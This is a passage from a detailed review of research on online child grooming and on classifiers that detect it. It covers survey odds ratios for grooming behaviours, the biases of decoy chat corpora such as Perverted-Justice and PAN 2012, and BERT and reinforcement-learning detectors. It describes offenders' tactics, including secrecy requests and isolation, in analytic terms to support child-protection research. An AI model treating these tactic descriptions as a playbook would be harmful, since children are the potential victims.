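The stages differed greatly in how well they separated the groups. The effect size was 0.63 for desensitisation, 0.48 for maintenance after abuse and 0.30 for victim selection, but only 0.18 each for access and isolation and for trust development. Survivors reported an average of 4.1 trust behaviours, compared with 3.1 among people describing ordinary men.

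For single behaviours, Jeglic and colleagues calculated odds ratios. If a share $p_1$ of the survivors and a share $p_0$ of the comparison group report a behaviour, the odds ratio is

$$\text{OR} = \frac{p_1/(1-p_1)}{p_0/(1-p_0)}$$

A value of 1 means the behaviour was equally common in both groups, and a value below 1 means it was more common among the ordinary men.

| Behaviour | Stage | Survivors | Comparison group | Odds ratio |
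|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charming, nice or likeable | Trust | 72% | 75% | 0.9 |
| Rewards and privileges | Trust | 24% | 19% | 1.4 |
| Compliments | Trust | 51% | 40% | 1.6 |
| Giving the child attention | Trust | 58% | 30% | 3.2 |
| Inappropriate sexual language | Desensitisation | 36% | 9% | 5.7 |
| Asking about the child's sexual experience | Desensitisation | 29% | 6% | 6.4 |
| Encouraging secrets | Maintenance | 32% | 3% | 14.5 |
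| Separating the child from family and peers | Access and isolation | 29% | 2% | 19.5 |
| Increasingly sexual touch | Desensitisation | 42% | 2% | 34.4 |
| Telling the child not to tell anyone | Maintenance | 44% | 2% | 46.5 |

Jeglic and colleagues describe odds ratios as how many times more likely a behaviour is in cases of abuse. This overstates the larger differences. Increasingly sexual touch, for example, was about 20 times as common among the survivors, not 34 times. Updating a probability requires the ratio of the two rates. Encouraging secrets was about ten times as common among the abusers, so if one adult in 100 is a groomer, as in the earlier example, encouraging secrets raises the probability that an adult is a groomer from 1% to about 9%. A compliment raises it to about 1.3%.

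Within desensitisation, touch and nudity have the largest odds ratios, but they may not appear in a chat log. The three items that consist of sexual talk (inappropriate language, questions about the child's sexual experience and stories about the adult's own) have odds ratios between 5.7 and 9.3, which makes them useful but much weaker signals. Secrecy is probably the best signal that software could detect.

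The meaning of a behaviour also depended on who the adult was. Rewards and privileges were more common from ordinary relatives (36%) than from abusers (24%), but rare from ordinary community figures (6%). Among the relatives, 3% asked about sexual experience, compared with 11% of the men in the non-family group, which included friends and romantic partners. That group most resembles the people a teenager chats with online, and its odds ratio for such questions was only 3.3. A detector without information about the relationship between two people has to average over these cases.

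Some of the differences come from the study's design. A third of the comparison group had to choose a community figure, which helps explain why working with youth organisations was far more common among the ordinary men (42%) than among the abusers (9%). Increasingly sexual touch is so close to abuse itself that it was almost bound to separate the groups. Jeglic and colleagues acknowledge that some maintenance items, such as making the child feel responsible, make little sense to someone with no abuse to report. The odds ratios for those items therefore partly reflect whether the question applied.

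### Why estimates run from 30% to 99%

The figure of 30 to 45% of abusers that Winters and colleagues cite is hard to reconcile with an earlier study, cited by Jeglic and colleagues, in which 99% of survivors had experienced grooming behaviour.

The 99% figure comes from *The Sexual Grooming Scale* (2021), in which Winters and Jeglic tested the 42-item questionnaire on 115 university students with a history of abuse. Students counted towards the 99% if they reported at least one of the 42 items. These include being a trusting child and having an abuser who was charming, nice or likeable, so almost any case would count as grooming, even a single assault by a stranger who had been pleasant beforehand. In 35% of these students' cases the abuse had happened once, and 9% of the abusers were strangers whom the student had known for less than a day.

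The red-flag study shows how easy this threshold is to meet. In the comparison group, 77% reported the trusting-child item, so at least that share of people with no history of abuse had "experienced grooming" by the same rule. The true share must be higher, since they reported nearly seven behaviours on average. A figure of 99% therefore doesn't mean that nearly all abusers groom in a way that distinguishes them from other adults.

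The lower estimates also have problems. Winters and Jeglic describe the older research on in-person grooming as dated and dependent on each researcher's own definition, and they warn that offenders may deny or fail to recognise what they did. The two estimates differ in whom researchers asked and what counted as grooming, so averaging them would be meaningless. Survivors reported an average of about 15 behaviours in the student sample and 14 in the later one. These averages are more informative than the 99%, but nobody has established how many behaviours, or which ones, should count as grooming.

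### Groomers and children in the same conversation

Chat logs also let researchers compare the two people talking. In *A corpus-assisted discourse analysis of children's and groomers' talk*, Evans and Lorenzo-Dus (2025) studied 75 logs from British police of chats between adults and real children. The logs date from 2014 to 2019 and contain about 69,000 words by groomers and 43,000 by children, most of them girls aged 13 to 17.

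The researchers took the 20 content words that groomers used most and the 20 that children used most, and found which other words tended to occur within three words of them. They then read the pairs in context and sorted them by function. The two sides were very similar. Pairs about particular topics made up 44% of the groomers' total and 41% of the children's, pairs that managed the conversation 28% and 27%, and pairs that managed the relationship 20% and 21%. All but one of the detailed categories appeared on both sides.

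Sex was the largest topic for both groomers and children, at 70% of the groomers' topic pairs and 62% of the children's. Evans and Lorenzo-Dus suggest that groomers deliberately blur the contrast between themselves and the child, and that both sides adopt an exaggerated style common in sexual talk online. They hold the adult wholly responsible for the abuse. Because the two sides write similarly, an outsider may need to know their ages to recognise the grooming.

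Groomers and children differed mostly in how they treated each other. Resistance accounted for 24% of the children's relationship-managing pairs and 5% of the groomers', and groomers resisted only in reaction to the child's reluctance. Groomers had a larger share of openings and children a larger share of closings, which fits a pattern of groomers repeatedly starting conversations and children repeatedly trying to leave them. Groomers tended to use emphasis when writing about sex, while children tended to use it when writing about feelings.

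Together with the Australian study, this is a fairly good reason to look at how the child and the adult respond to each other. The child's reluctance and the adult's response to it are prominent in both sets of logs with real children. A classifier given only the adult's messages would miss the child's side of that exchange, and one that pools both people's words would make it harder to tell who was responding to whom.

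The percentages count types of word pair, not messages, so a pair that occurred five times weighs as much as one that occurred 500 times. Because the method starts with the 20 most frequent words, it could also miss a request for secrecy that an offender makes only once or twice. A more serious problem for a detector is that Evans and Lorenzo-Dus compared the speakers within grooming chats but did not compare those chats with ordinary ones. The features that distinguish an adult from a child in these logs might also distinguish a persistent teenager from a reluctant one.

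### Reading the stages back into a case

Bennett and O'Donohue argued in 2014 that many behaviours usually listed as grooming look like normal adult behaviour, and that people identify grooming more easily once they know about the abuse. If a gift is counted as grooming only after a conviction, then finding gifts in the histories of convicted men doesn't confirm the model, nor does it help someone who has to judge a gift when it is given.

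Experiments with invented cases support part of this objection. Jeglic and colleagues describe a 2016 experiment in which Winters and Jeglic gave 525 students a short account of a man's behaviour towards a child and told some of them that he later abused the child. The experiment found hindsight bias. (Jeglic and colleagues' summary attributes the bias to the students who did not know the outcome, presumably by mistake.) In 2022, Spenard and Cash found the same bias in 156 students.

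It is less clear whether people can recognise grooming in advance. In the 2016 experiment, readers of an account with grooming behaviours put the likelihood of abuse at about 30%, compared with about 20% for an account without them. In 2017, Winters and Jeglic gave 393 students one of six accounts, five of which contained behaviours from one or all of the first four stages. Their ratings did not differ between the accounts with grooming behaviours and the one without, but each account had only about 65 readers, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

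Attention and praise alone raise the probability of abuse only slightly, so a low rating in either experiment isn't necessarily a mistake, though both are usually cited as showing that lay people recognise grooming poorly. The more useful result from 2016 is that students worried most about isolation and touch, which were also among the behaviours that best separated the groups in the red-flag study.

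Winters and colleagues replied to the objection by suggesting that three things could still distinguish grooming: behaviours that are alarming by themselves, high frequency, and combinations of behaviours. The red-flag study supports the first suggestion and part of the second, since the abusers used a wider range of behaviours. It did not measure how often they repeated each one or test combinations, which Jeglic and colleagues leave for future research.

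A combination of behaviours could be stronger evidence than any one alone. The starting point is again one groomer in 100 adults. Encouraging secrets multiplies the odds by about ten, and asking about the child's sexual experience multiplies them by nearly five. If the two behaviours were independent within each group, an adult who did both would have about a 33% probability of being a groomer, compared with 9% for secrets alone. But they may well not be independent. If the 3% of ordinary men who encouraged secrets also asked about sex, the second behaviour would add nothing to the first. The published table doesn't show how often the two occurred together, because it lists each behaviour separately.

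The red-flag study is also open to the hindsight objection it set out to answer. Survivors knew they had been abused, and the questionnaire asked them which behaviours their abuser may have used to win their trust. The comparison group read a neutral version about how an adult might develop trust with a child. Survivors could easily come to see ordinary attention as part of a plan, so hindsight may partly explain the gap between 58% and 30% for attention. It is a much less plausible explanation for reports of sexual touch or of being told not to tell anyone. The largest differences are therefore probably real, though the modest ones for trust-building may not be.

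Jeglic and colleagues consider a study that follows children over time nearly impossible, for practical and ethical reasons. Chat logs partly solve this problem because they preserve what people wrote before anyone knew the outcome, but the people who code the logs still know how each case ended. A fairer test would mix grooming chats with ordinary ones, including teenagers flirting and adults talking about sex, and have people label the stages without knowing which chats were which. Gupta and colleagues left open whether the stages also appear in ordinary chats, and neither Black and colleagues nor Powell and colleagues coded any ordinary chats.

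## The chat collections used to train detectors

A classifier learns to recognise grooming from examples of grooming and of ordinary conversation. It can pick up any difference between the two sets, including differences unrelated to grooming. The grooming examples used to train nearly all published detectors come from one archive of chats with decoys, and most of the ordinary two-person chats in the main benchmark come from a website that paired strangers.

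### One archive of grooming

The archive belongs to Perverted-Justice, whose volunteers posed as children in chat rooms from 2004 until 2019. It holds 622 logs, according to Kinzel's *The Language of Online Child Sexual Groomers* (2021). When Vogt and colleagues surveyed work on detection, they knew of only one study that had used grooming chats with real children. Those chats came from MovieStarPlanet, an online game for children, and are not public.

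The Perverted-Justice logs let researchers follow a chat from its first message to its last. Courts convicted the offenders, so researchers don't have to guess whether the adult meant harm. But a conviction doesn't show which messages were grooming, and the archive contains no harmless chats, so researchers had to label the messages and supply harmless chats themselves.

### Programmers and strangers

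The most widely used harmless chats come from a contest, PAN's *Sexual Predator Identification 2012* (2012). Entrants had to find the offenders in a large set of chats, then the lines most typical of their behaviour. According to Inches's *Statistical Models for the Analysis of Short User-Generated Documents* (2015), the organisers wanted everyday private conversations but found that few people publish them, so they used two other sources.

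The first was Internet Relay Chat (IRC), a system of public chat channels. The organisers used channels that were mostly about software topics, such as web standards, Linux and programming languages. The second was Omegle, a website that paired anonymous strangers to chat. Some Omegle conversations were sexual, and the organisers deliberately included these to make the offenders harder to find.

The organisers cut each log wherever the users had paused for more than 25 minutes, and discarded segments of more than 150 messages. This limit removed a fifth of the Perverted-Justice segments but less than 1% of the Omegle ones, so the collection leaves out many of the longest stretches of grooming. The released collection has 222,055 segments, of which 8,044 (3.6%) come from Perverted-Justice. The organisers thought the realistic share was much lower, since earlier research had classed 0.25% of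 searches on file-sharing networks as paedophile queries. They raised the share about tenfold to keep the task feasible.

Grooming chats have two participants, and 92% of the harmless two-person segments come from Omegle. Chats between friends, couples or relatives are almost absent. A detector trained on this collection therefore mostly learns to distinguish offenders writing to decoys from strangers who will probably never speak again. Vogt and colleagues illustrate this with two excerpts from grooming chats that one of their models flagged. They thought either excerpt could have come from an ordinary chat between lovers, and concluded that whatever triggered the flags separates grooming from other chats only in their data.

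Trust-building in the early stages of grooming resembles the start of a friendship or a romance, and a detector trained on a collection with hardly any friendships or romances can't learn the difference. It could learn to treat affection as a sign of grooming, which would raise its score on the test data.

A classifier might also learn to recognise the website a chat came from instead of the behaviour. Lykousas and Patsakis (2020), in *Large-scale analysis of grooming in modern social networks*, point out that the PAN collection still contains cues specific to each platform, which may have inflated the contestants' scores. The language is also dated. Vogt and colleagues note that their data, which come from the same sources, contain no emojis.

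The PAN collection labels individual users as offenders. According to *Conversation Level Constraints on Pedophile*, a contest entry, 142 of the 97,671 users in the training part (0.15%) have this label. The organisers gave no guidelines on which lines to count as grooming, so the entry used its own dictionary of suspicious expressions, compiled from a published account of grooming stages. Researchers who classify segments usually count every segment from an offender's chat as grooming, but Vogt and colleagues observe that many of the short ones contain no predatory language.

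### Turning a theory into labels

ChatCoder2, which McGhee and colleagues created in 2011, contains 497 complete Perverted-Justice chats and no harmless ones. In 155 of the chats, they labelled individual messages from both decoys and offenders, using categories based on luring communication theory. The categories are three phases (exchange of personal information, grooming, and approach) and a remainder for messages that fit none of them.

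An and colleagues then reduced the four labels to two, so that each turn is either risky or safe.

| Component of luring theory | ChatCoder2 label | Label in An and colleagues' version |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive trust development | Personal information | Safe |
| Grooming (desensitisation and reframing) | Grooming | Risky |
| Isolation | None of its own | Depends on the label the message received |
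| Approach | Approach | Risky |
| None | Other | Safe |

Both steps drop detail from the theory. Deceptive trust development, the core of the theory, includes praise, small talk and talk about relationships, but the nearest ChatCoder2 label covers only the exchange of personal information. A compliment without personal information or sexual content would presumably be labelled "other". The choice between these two labels doesn't affect the second step, because An and colleagues count both as safe. It is less clear which label isolation would get. In one chat that An and colleagues describe, the offender's attempt to isolate the child belongs to the approach stage, but a request for secrecy during friendly conversation might be labelled differently.

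Trust-building was the part of the theory that was supposed to give an early warning, but this scheme counts it as safe. An and colleagues also apply this rule to scoring, so an alarm raised while an offender is still winning the child's trust counts as an error, even though the offender went on to groom the child. Training penalizes their system for such alarms, and the penalty is larger the earlier the alarm comes.

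They have good reason for this, since they wanted fewer false alarms, and trust-building did little to distinguish abusers from ordinary men in the red-flag survey by Jeglic and colleagues. But a detector that succeeds on these labels has learned to recognize sexual talk, reframing and plans to meet, so its success would be weak evidence that anyone can detect grooming before those begin.

The scheme probably does little to delay detection in a typical decoy chat. Vogt and colleagues used the ChatCoder2 labels to work out when a chat had accumulated about 20 grooming messages. The median was 90 messages into the conversation, while the median complete chat was 1,055 messages long. A detector that ignored trust-building could therefore flag most of these chats early. However, the standard deviation for reaching 20 grooming messages was about 200 messages, so some chats took far longer to get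 there, and the scheme delays detection most in those.

The older practice of labelling whole segments has the opposite fault. If every segment of an offender's chat is labelled as grooming, even a segment of greetings is included, and flagging it is scored as correct. But the detector may be recognising only the style of a Perverted-Justice chat, since nothing in a greeting reveals an offender's purpose. Neither scheme trains a detector to distinguish an offender's trust-building from anyone else's. That would require long harmless chats in which people become close, and labels that mark trust-building in both the harmless chats and the offenders' chats.

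Labels for single messages also depend on judgement. Vogt and colleagues did not require them for their task because they considered choosing the first grooming message in a chat highly subjective. In *Detecting Relevant Information in High-Volume Chat Logs*, Alves, Pedroso and colleagues (2023) used 288 Perverted-Justice logs in which earlier researchers had marked phrases from eight stages of grooming, though only in the offenders' messages. Alves and colleagues excluded seven logs with missing or partial annotation, and merged the eight stages because they only wanted to find relevant phrases.

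An and colleagues label the offender's strategy in more detail, but they acknowledge that their labels don't describe the child's state or response. In the police logs from Britain and Australia, the child's reluctance and the adult's reaction to it were among the more distinctive features, and a detector trained on these labels isn't directly trained to recognize them.

### Long grooming chats and short harmless ones

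Testing early detection requires complete grooming chats, to measure how soon an alarm comes, and harmless chats, to count false alarms. ChatCoder2 has complete grooming chats but no harmless ones, and PAN has only segments of chats. Vogt and colleagues combined the two into PANC, which contains all 497 ChatCoder2 chats and 29,331 harmless PAN segments. They kept only segments with two participants and 6 to 150 messages.

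Vogt and colleagues had only segments of harmless chats, so they ran two tests. They measured speed on the complete grooming chats. To measure precision and recall, they cut the grooming chats into segments too. The grooming segments averaged 64 messages, and the harmless ones averaged 36. The researchers warned that they didn't know how well accuracy on segments would reflect accuracy on whole chats.

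An and colleagues dropped this precaution. They used the full length of the 155 grooming chats that had labelled turns, and treated the harmless segments as complete conversations.

| Part of the data | Grooming chats | Average turns | Harmless segments | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 77 | 1,430 | 519 | 121 |
| Validation | 9 | 1,340 | 52 | 118 |
| Test | 69 | 2,050 | 11,733 | 36 |

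The average grooming chat in the test set is about 57 times as long as the average harmless one. This can flatter a detector, because a detector that makes a decision at every turn has far more opportunities to fire in a long chat. Suppose that a detector ignores the text and fires at random with probability $q$ at each turn. The chance that it flags a chat of $n$ turns is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

A detector that ignores the text and raises an alarm at each turn with probability $q = 1/500$ would flag about 7% of chats with 36 turns and 98% of chats with 2,050 turns. A few very long chats raise the average length, but the detector would still flag 88% of chats at the median length of 1,055 messages. If a researcher counted any alarm in a grooming chat as a success, this detector would appear to have high recall and a modest false-positive rate.

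A detector that only counted messages would do even better on PANC. No harmless segment there has more than 150 messages, so raising an alarm at message 151 would catch more than half of the grooming chats without any false alarms.

Real detectors don't work like this, and An and colleagues took two steps that limit the problem. They chose mostly harmless segments of more than 100 turns for training, which makes it harder for a model to learn that only grooming chats are long. They also count an alarm in a grooming chat as correct only if it falls on a turn labelled risky, so a random alarm often gets no credit.

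Neither step corrects the count of false alarms. A harmless segment of 36 turns gives the detector 36 chances to raise a false alarm, whereas two friends who write to each other every day would give it thousands. Grooming is also less rare in the test set than it seems, because grooming chats are 0.6% of the conversations but contain about a quarter of the turns.

Complete Omegle chats would not solve this, because few are long. Only 1% of the Omegle conversations that the PAN organisers collected had more than 150 messages. A fair test needs harmless private conversations that last for weeks between people who know each other, and the organisers couldn't find any.

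### Decoys and children

Gupta and colleagues called their own Perverted-Justice data biased because no child took part in the chats. A decoy has different aims from a child and has to follow rules. Ringenberg, in *The DVL in the Details*, explains that decoys and police officers are not allowed to make the first contact, suggest a meeting or start a sexual conversation. They are also gathering evidence, so they often respond positively to messages that most people would find awkward or inappropriate. Ringenberg compared chats involving decoys, officers and real victims, and found differences in the stages of grooming and the strategies within them.

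The decoys' limits also affect which offenders appear in the archive. Lykousas and Patsakis note that an adult volunteer couldn't send pictures or appear on a webcam, and argue that offenders who mainly want images, and want them quickly, would move on, leaving few of their chats in the archive. In the Australian logs with real children, the largest group of men fitted that description fairly well, since they raised sex early and had little interest in meeting.

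Threats are also missing from the decoy chats. Schneevogt, Chiang and Grant (2018), in *Do Perverted Justice chat logs contain examples of Overt Persuasion*, searched all 622 logs for forceful persuasion and sexual extortion (blackmail for sexual purposes). They found little openly persuasive language and no extortion. Earlier research had found both in one offender's chats with real children. The archive is large enough to make the absence of extortion from decoy chats convincing, but one offender's chats are too few to show how common extortion is with real victims.

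Other evidence favours the decoy chats. *Online Child Sexual Grooming Discourse* (Lorenzo-Dus, Evans and Mullineux-Morgan, 2023) analyses grooming conversations from several sources, including law enforcement. Evans and Lorenzo-Dus describe a 2023 comparison in which researchers applied the same categories to offenders' messages in the whole Perverted-Justice archive and in British police logs of chats with real children. The relative frequencies of the main tactics were very similar.

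These findings are compatible, because offenders may use praise, sexual talk and requests to meet in similar proportions with decoys and children, while some may threaten only children, who may have sent a picture that an offender can use against them. A comparison of the main tactics could easily miss this difference, especially if its categories came from earlier research on decoy chats. The similarity also applies only to what offenders write. Evans and Lorenzo-Dus knew of no study that had compared the language of decoys with that of children in grooming chats.

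Decoy chats are therefore probably a reasonable source of examples of an offender's common tactics, but a poor source of examples of coercion and of the child's replies. The missing threats may matter less for detection than they seem to, because a threat is often recognisable in a single message, so a message-level filter might catch it. The child's replies are harder to replace, because a detector that reads both sides of a decoy chat learns how an adult gathering evidence responds to an offender, and a frightened or reluctant child may respond quite differently.

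### Why researchers keep using decoys

Vogt and colleagues explain that many countries, including Germany, prohibit even obtaining chat logs with sexual content that involve children, so researchers there can't use real grooming chats outside a criminal investigation. The prohibition doesn't cover the Perverted-Justice logs because both participants were adults.

Even where the law allows access, researchers depend on the police and the courts. Inches found law enforcement agencies reluctant to cooperate, and the PAN organisers gave up on obtaining real cases. Alves and colleagues mention judicial secrecy, which protects the children and keeps the evidence confidential. Evans and Lorenzo-Dus did obtain British police logs, but under an agreement that restricts access to their team and prevents them from publishing details of the children's and offenders' ages and genders. They anonymised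 the logs and kept them on a secure university system. These protections for the children are sensible, but they prevent other researchers from training a detector on the same logs or checking a published result.

Labelling is ethically difficult because somebody has to read the chats, a concern An and colleagues raise about hiring annotators. They had only 77 labelled grooming chats for training, which they considered too few to cover the ways offenders vary their strategies.

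Lykousas and Patsakis tried to avoid decoys by collecting chats from LiveMe, a live-streaming app where viewers write messages to the person on camera. The data come from real users, include emojis and virtual gifts, and are available to researchers and law enforcement on request. But Lykousas and Patsakis had to infer which chats contained grooming from the content and the users' behaviour, and they could show only that some of the grooming may have targeted minors. Unlike the Perverted-Justice logs, in which convicted offenders talk to decoys rather than children, the LiveMe data have no convictions to confirm the labels.

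Companies have access to far larger collections. YouTube and Microsoft use automated systems to look for grooming, and YouTube has people check what its system flags. Vogt and colleagues knew of no published details about how such systems work or how accurate they are.

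## How grooming classifiers work

Published grooming classifiers differ mainly in what they classify. Some early ones sorted the participants in a grooming chat into offenders and supposed children, and others labeled each line with a stage of grooming. Entrants in the 2012 PAN contest had to identify offenders among many users, and more recent systems decide after each message whether to raise an alarm. Scores from these tasks aren't comparable, even though nearly all the grooming chats come from the same archive.

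### Stage labels for single lines

Early programs for labelling grooming stages used hand-written rules. *Learning to Identify Internet Sexual Predation* (McGhee, Bayzick and colleagues, 2011) describes a program that matches phrases and applies rules to assign each chat line to a category from luring communication theory. The program labelled 68% of lines correctly. McGhee and colleagues also tried decision trees and instance-based learning, which labels a new line by its similarity to stored ones, but neither significantly improved on the rules.

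An accuracy of 68% is less impressive than it sounds, because most lines in a grooming chat belong to no stage. *Detecting Child Grooming Behaviour Patterns on Social Media* (Cano, Fernandez and Alani, 2014) used 50 transcripts with similar labels, and 10,871 of the 18,100 labelled lines fell outside the stages. A program that labelled every line "none" would have been right 60% of the time on those transcripts.

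*Utilizing document classification for grooming attack recognition* (Michalopoulos and Mavridis, 2011) replaced word matching with document classification, which learns the typical words of each class from examples. According to *Sexual predator detection in chats with chained classifiers* (Escalante, Villatoro-Tello and colleagues, 2013), the best version scored close to 96% at sorting messages into three classes of grooming message: gaining access, deceptive relationship and sexual affair. The score is good evidence that the classes differ from one another in vocabulary, but it doesn't show that any of them differs from ordinary chat.

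Cano and colleagues trained one classifier for each of three stages: trust development, grooming in the narrow sense of luring theory, and approach. Each had to separate the lines of its stage from offenders' lines that belonged to no stage. They scored the classifiers with F1, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Single words alone gave an average F1 of 0.868. The researchers then added grammar, sentiment, sentence length, psychological word lists and the kind of event each sentence refers to. Average precision rose from 0.77 to 0.85, but recall fell from 1.00 to 0.87, so F1 dropped slightly, to 0.856. Almost all the loss came from trust development. F1 for the other two stages rose by less than 0.01.

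A recall of exactly 1.00 is odd, because the classifiers achieved it even when their only features were three-word sequences, which few chat lines share. Precision in that test was below 0.6, so the classifiers may have assigned a line to the stage by default when it contained no familiar sequence. The task was also easier than real annotation, because Cano and colleagues kept only the lines that two analysts labelled the same way. They suggest that recognising stages could reduce false alarms on sexual chats between adults, but they didn't test this, since all their lines came from offenders.

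### Finding offenders among users

In the PAN contest of 2012, entrants instead had to identify the 254 offenders among the 218,702 users in the test data. The winning entry, by Villatoro-Tello and colleagues, used two classifiers. The first picked out suspicious conversations, and the second distinguished the offender from the supposed child in each. Both used a bag of words, which records the words in a text but not their order. As Escalante and colleagues describe it, the design does not model stages of grooming.

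The organisers ranked the entries with a weighted version of F1:

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,PR}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

PAN's organizers set the F-score's β to 0.5 for finding offenders, which gives precision more weight, and to 3 for finding the offenders' most typical lines, which gives recall more weight. PAN lists the winning score for finding offenders as 0.9346.

A high official score can hide low recall. The entry described in *Conversation Level Constraints on Pedophile Detection in Chat Rooms* (Peersman, Vaassen and colleagues, 2012) scored 0.81 on the official measure and placed sixth, but it missed 102 of the 254 offenders, a recall of 0.60. It named 170 users as offenders and was right about 152 of them, a precision of 0.89. Its F1 was 0.72.

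The winner scored 0.0002 for finding lines. The team may have put little effort into that half of the contest, but even the best score there was only 0.4762. The high scores for identifying offenders also don't measure how early a classifier can detect them. A detector that has to protect a child can't wait until an offender has written a lot, but a classifier in the contest could pool everything a user had written, and the most prolific offender in the training data had posted in 182 conversations.

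Peersman and colleagues combined judgements at three levels. Their message-level classifier found 11,153 of the offenders' 15,702 posts in the validation data, but it also flagged 53,563 posts by other people. A second classifier, which judged all of a user's posts together, was much more precise. The researchers took a weighted average of the two classifiers' probabilities, with 73% of the weight on the user-level classifier.

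The last step dealt with chats in which the system had labelled both participants as offenders, probably because the supposed child repeated some of the offender's vocabulary. No conversation in the data contained more than one offender, so the researchers made the system choose between the two. In validation, this reduced the number of people wrongly labelled as offenders from ten to three without losing any correctly identified offenders. The rule requires no theory of grooming beyond the fact that the two people have different roles.

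The same entry is one of the few in the contest that used grooming stages directly. Peersman and colleagues compiled a dictionary of expressions for six categories, including reframing, isolation from adult supervision, and approach. They left out trust-building because they didn't find it especially distinctive of grooming. As a filter on one training set, the dictionary kept 98% of the offenders but also 48% of everybody else, so a match only doubles the odds that a user is an offender. When the researchers used the dictionary to find the offenders' incriminating lines, 1,688 of the 4,717 lines it selected were correct.

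### Cutting a chat into thirds

Escalante and colleagues tried to build the stages into the classifier. They split each user's messages, in order, into three equal parts and trained a classifier on each part, hoping the parts would correspond to the three classes of Michalopoulos and Mavridis. They then chained the classifiers so that the output of each became an input to the next.

A classifier trained on all of a user's text had an F1 of 65.4%. One trained on only the first third scored 73.2%, and the ones trained on each of the other thirds scored 64.7% and 66.7%. Escalante and colleagues concluded that offenders start conversations differently from other people, but the openings could also differ because the other chats came from different websites.

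The best chain used the second part of the chat, then the third, then the first. The order of a chain determines only which classifier receives the others' outputs, so this result isn't evidence against a fixed sequence of stages. Putting the strongest classifier last worked best, whichever part of the chat it came from. Equal thirds of a chat are also a poor substitute for stages. Gupta and colleagues had already advised developers to look for plans to meet throughout a chat, not only at its end.

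Escalante and colleagues raised F1 to 79.0% by averaging many chains. The two-step system that won the contest, built by a team that overlapped with theirs, had reached 87.3% on the same data without dividing anything into stages.

### Judging a chat while it runs

Vogt and colleagues moved the task from completed chats to chats still in progress. Their system has two tiers. The first is BERT, a language model pre-trained on large amounts of text, which they trained further to label a window of up to 50 consecutive messages as grooming or not. Whenever a new message arrives, the window moves forward and BERT labels the new window.

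The second tier counts how many of the last ten windows BERT labelled as grooming, and raises an alarm when the count reaches a threshold, which the researchers call "skepticism" and set at five. This stops a single suspicious window from setting off an alarm. (The researchers write that the count must exceed the threshold, but they also tested a threshold of ten, which a count out of ten could never exceed.)

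The ten windows counted in the second tier overlap heavily, so five grooming labels provide less evidence than five independent labels would. Neighbouring full windows share 49 of their 50 messages, and ten consecutive windows cover only 59 messages. If one explicit message makes BERT label a window as grooming, that message will still be in the next four windows and could produce all five labels. The threshold therefore filters out brief changes in the classifier's output, but it doesn't check whether a conversation has been escalating for a long time.

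This design does not represent stages. BERT was trained on segments of chats, and every segment of a grooming chat had the same label. Unlike a bag of words, BERT takes account of context. Vogt and colleagues think this may help it recognise indirect language such as innuendo, where earlier systems probably depended on particular words. In a separate test on chat segments, the largest version of BERT beat the best previous method by as much as 8% in F1 when both were given only the first tenth of each segment's text. The advantage shrank as the amount of text increased.

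They also tested MobileBERT, a version small enough for a phone. A company's server can't read end-to-end encrypted chats, so a detector for those chats has to run on a participant's device. *Enhancing Privacy in the Early Detection of Sexual Predators Through Federated Learning* (2025) addresses the related problem of collecting training data. In federated learning, each device trains the model on its own chats and sends back the changes to the model, while the messages stay on the device.

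### Putting a price on delay

A detector can improve its F1 by waiting, so Vogt and colleagues scored their systems with latency-weighted F1, which reduces the score for late alarms. If an alarm comes at message $l$, the penalty is

$$\text{penalty}(l) = -1 + \frac{2}{1+\exp(-p(l-1))}$$

The penalty is zero at the first message and approaches 1 as the chat goes on, at a rate set by the constant $p$. The usual choice of $p$ makes the penalty 0.5 at the median chat length, but Vogt and colleagues considered that far too late for a grooming chat. They made it 0.5 at message 90 instead, the median point at which a chat had accumulated about 20 grooming messages. This gives $p = \ln 3/89 \approx 0.0123$.

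For an alarm at message 18, the exponent is $-0.0123 \times 17 \approx -0.21$, and $\exp(-0.21)$ is about 0.81. The penalty is therefore $-1 + 2/1.81$, or about 0.10.

| Alarm at message | 1 | 18 | 54 | 90 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | 0 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 1 − penalty | 1 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

The speed of a system is 1 minus the median penalty over the grooming chats it flagged, and latency-weighted F1 is F1 multiplied by speed. BERT-base, the middle-sized model, had the highest latency-weighted F1 at 0.81, compared with 0.67 for BERT-large and 0.58 for MobileBERT. BERT-base had an F1 of 0.89, its speed averaged 0.91 over three training runs, and its median alarm came at message 18. The F1 values come from segments and the speeds from complete chats, so each latency-weighted score combines results from two different tests.

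Raising the threshold in the second tier meant that a smaller share of alarms were false, but alarms came later and missed more grooming conversations. For BERT-base and MobileBERT, latency-weighted F1 hardly changed between thresholds of three and seven, so a platform can't use that metric to choose between these settings. The choice depends on how bad a false accusation is compared with a late warning, which Vogt and colleagues leave to an ethical assessment of each application. They don't consider their models ready for real use.

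Defining speed by a median is a more serious weakness for anyone interested in slow grooming. Suppose one detector fires at message 18 in every grooming chat, and another fires at message 18 in 51 chats out of 100 but at message 1,000 in the other 49. Both have the same speed. Chats with long build-ups are a minority, so a detector could flag all of them far too late without lowering its speed score. Grooming chats that the detector misses entirely don't affect speed either, though they do lower recall.

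An alarm at message 18 is also puzzling, because the typical labelled chat does not reach 20 grooming messages until message 90. BERT-base therefore often raised an alarm when the conversation contained little that the annotators called grooming. It may have detected an offender building trust or the style of a Perverted-Justice chat, and the metric gives equal credit for either.

### Learning when to stop

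An and colleagues wanted a detector that fires when something risky happens, rather than at any point in a grooming chat. They used the two-way turn labels derived from luring theory, in which sexual talk, reframing and approach are risky and trust-building is safe. At every turn, their system decides whether to let the conversation continue or to stop and raise an alarm.

Training has two phases. In the first, supervised phase, RoBERTa, a language model related to BERT, learns to predict whether the current turn is risky, given up to 50 turns of history. In the second, the researchers freeze the language model and train only the small network that makes the final decision, using reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system's decisions according to rewards. They call the complete method SCoRL, for speed control reinforcement learning.

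Each conversation produces one reward, which depends on how it ends:

$$r = \begin{cases} 1-\text{penalty}(t) & \text{if the system stops at a risky turn } t\\ -(1-\text{penalty}(t)) & \text{if it stops at a safe turn } t\\ +1 & \text{if it lets a harmless chat run to the end}\\ -1 & \text{if it lets a grooming chat run to the end}\end{cases}$$

The penalty is the same function as before, except that An and colleagues set $p$ separately for each conversation, as Vogt and colleagues had suggested. In a grooming chat, the penalty reaches 0.5 at the 20th risky turn. In a harmless chat, it reaches 0.5 at the median length of harmless chats.

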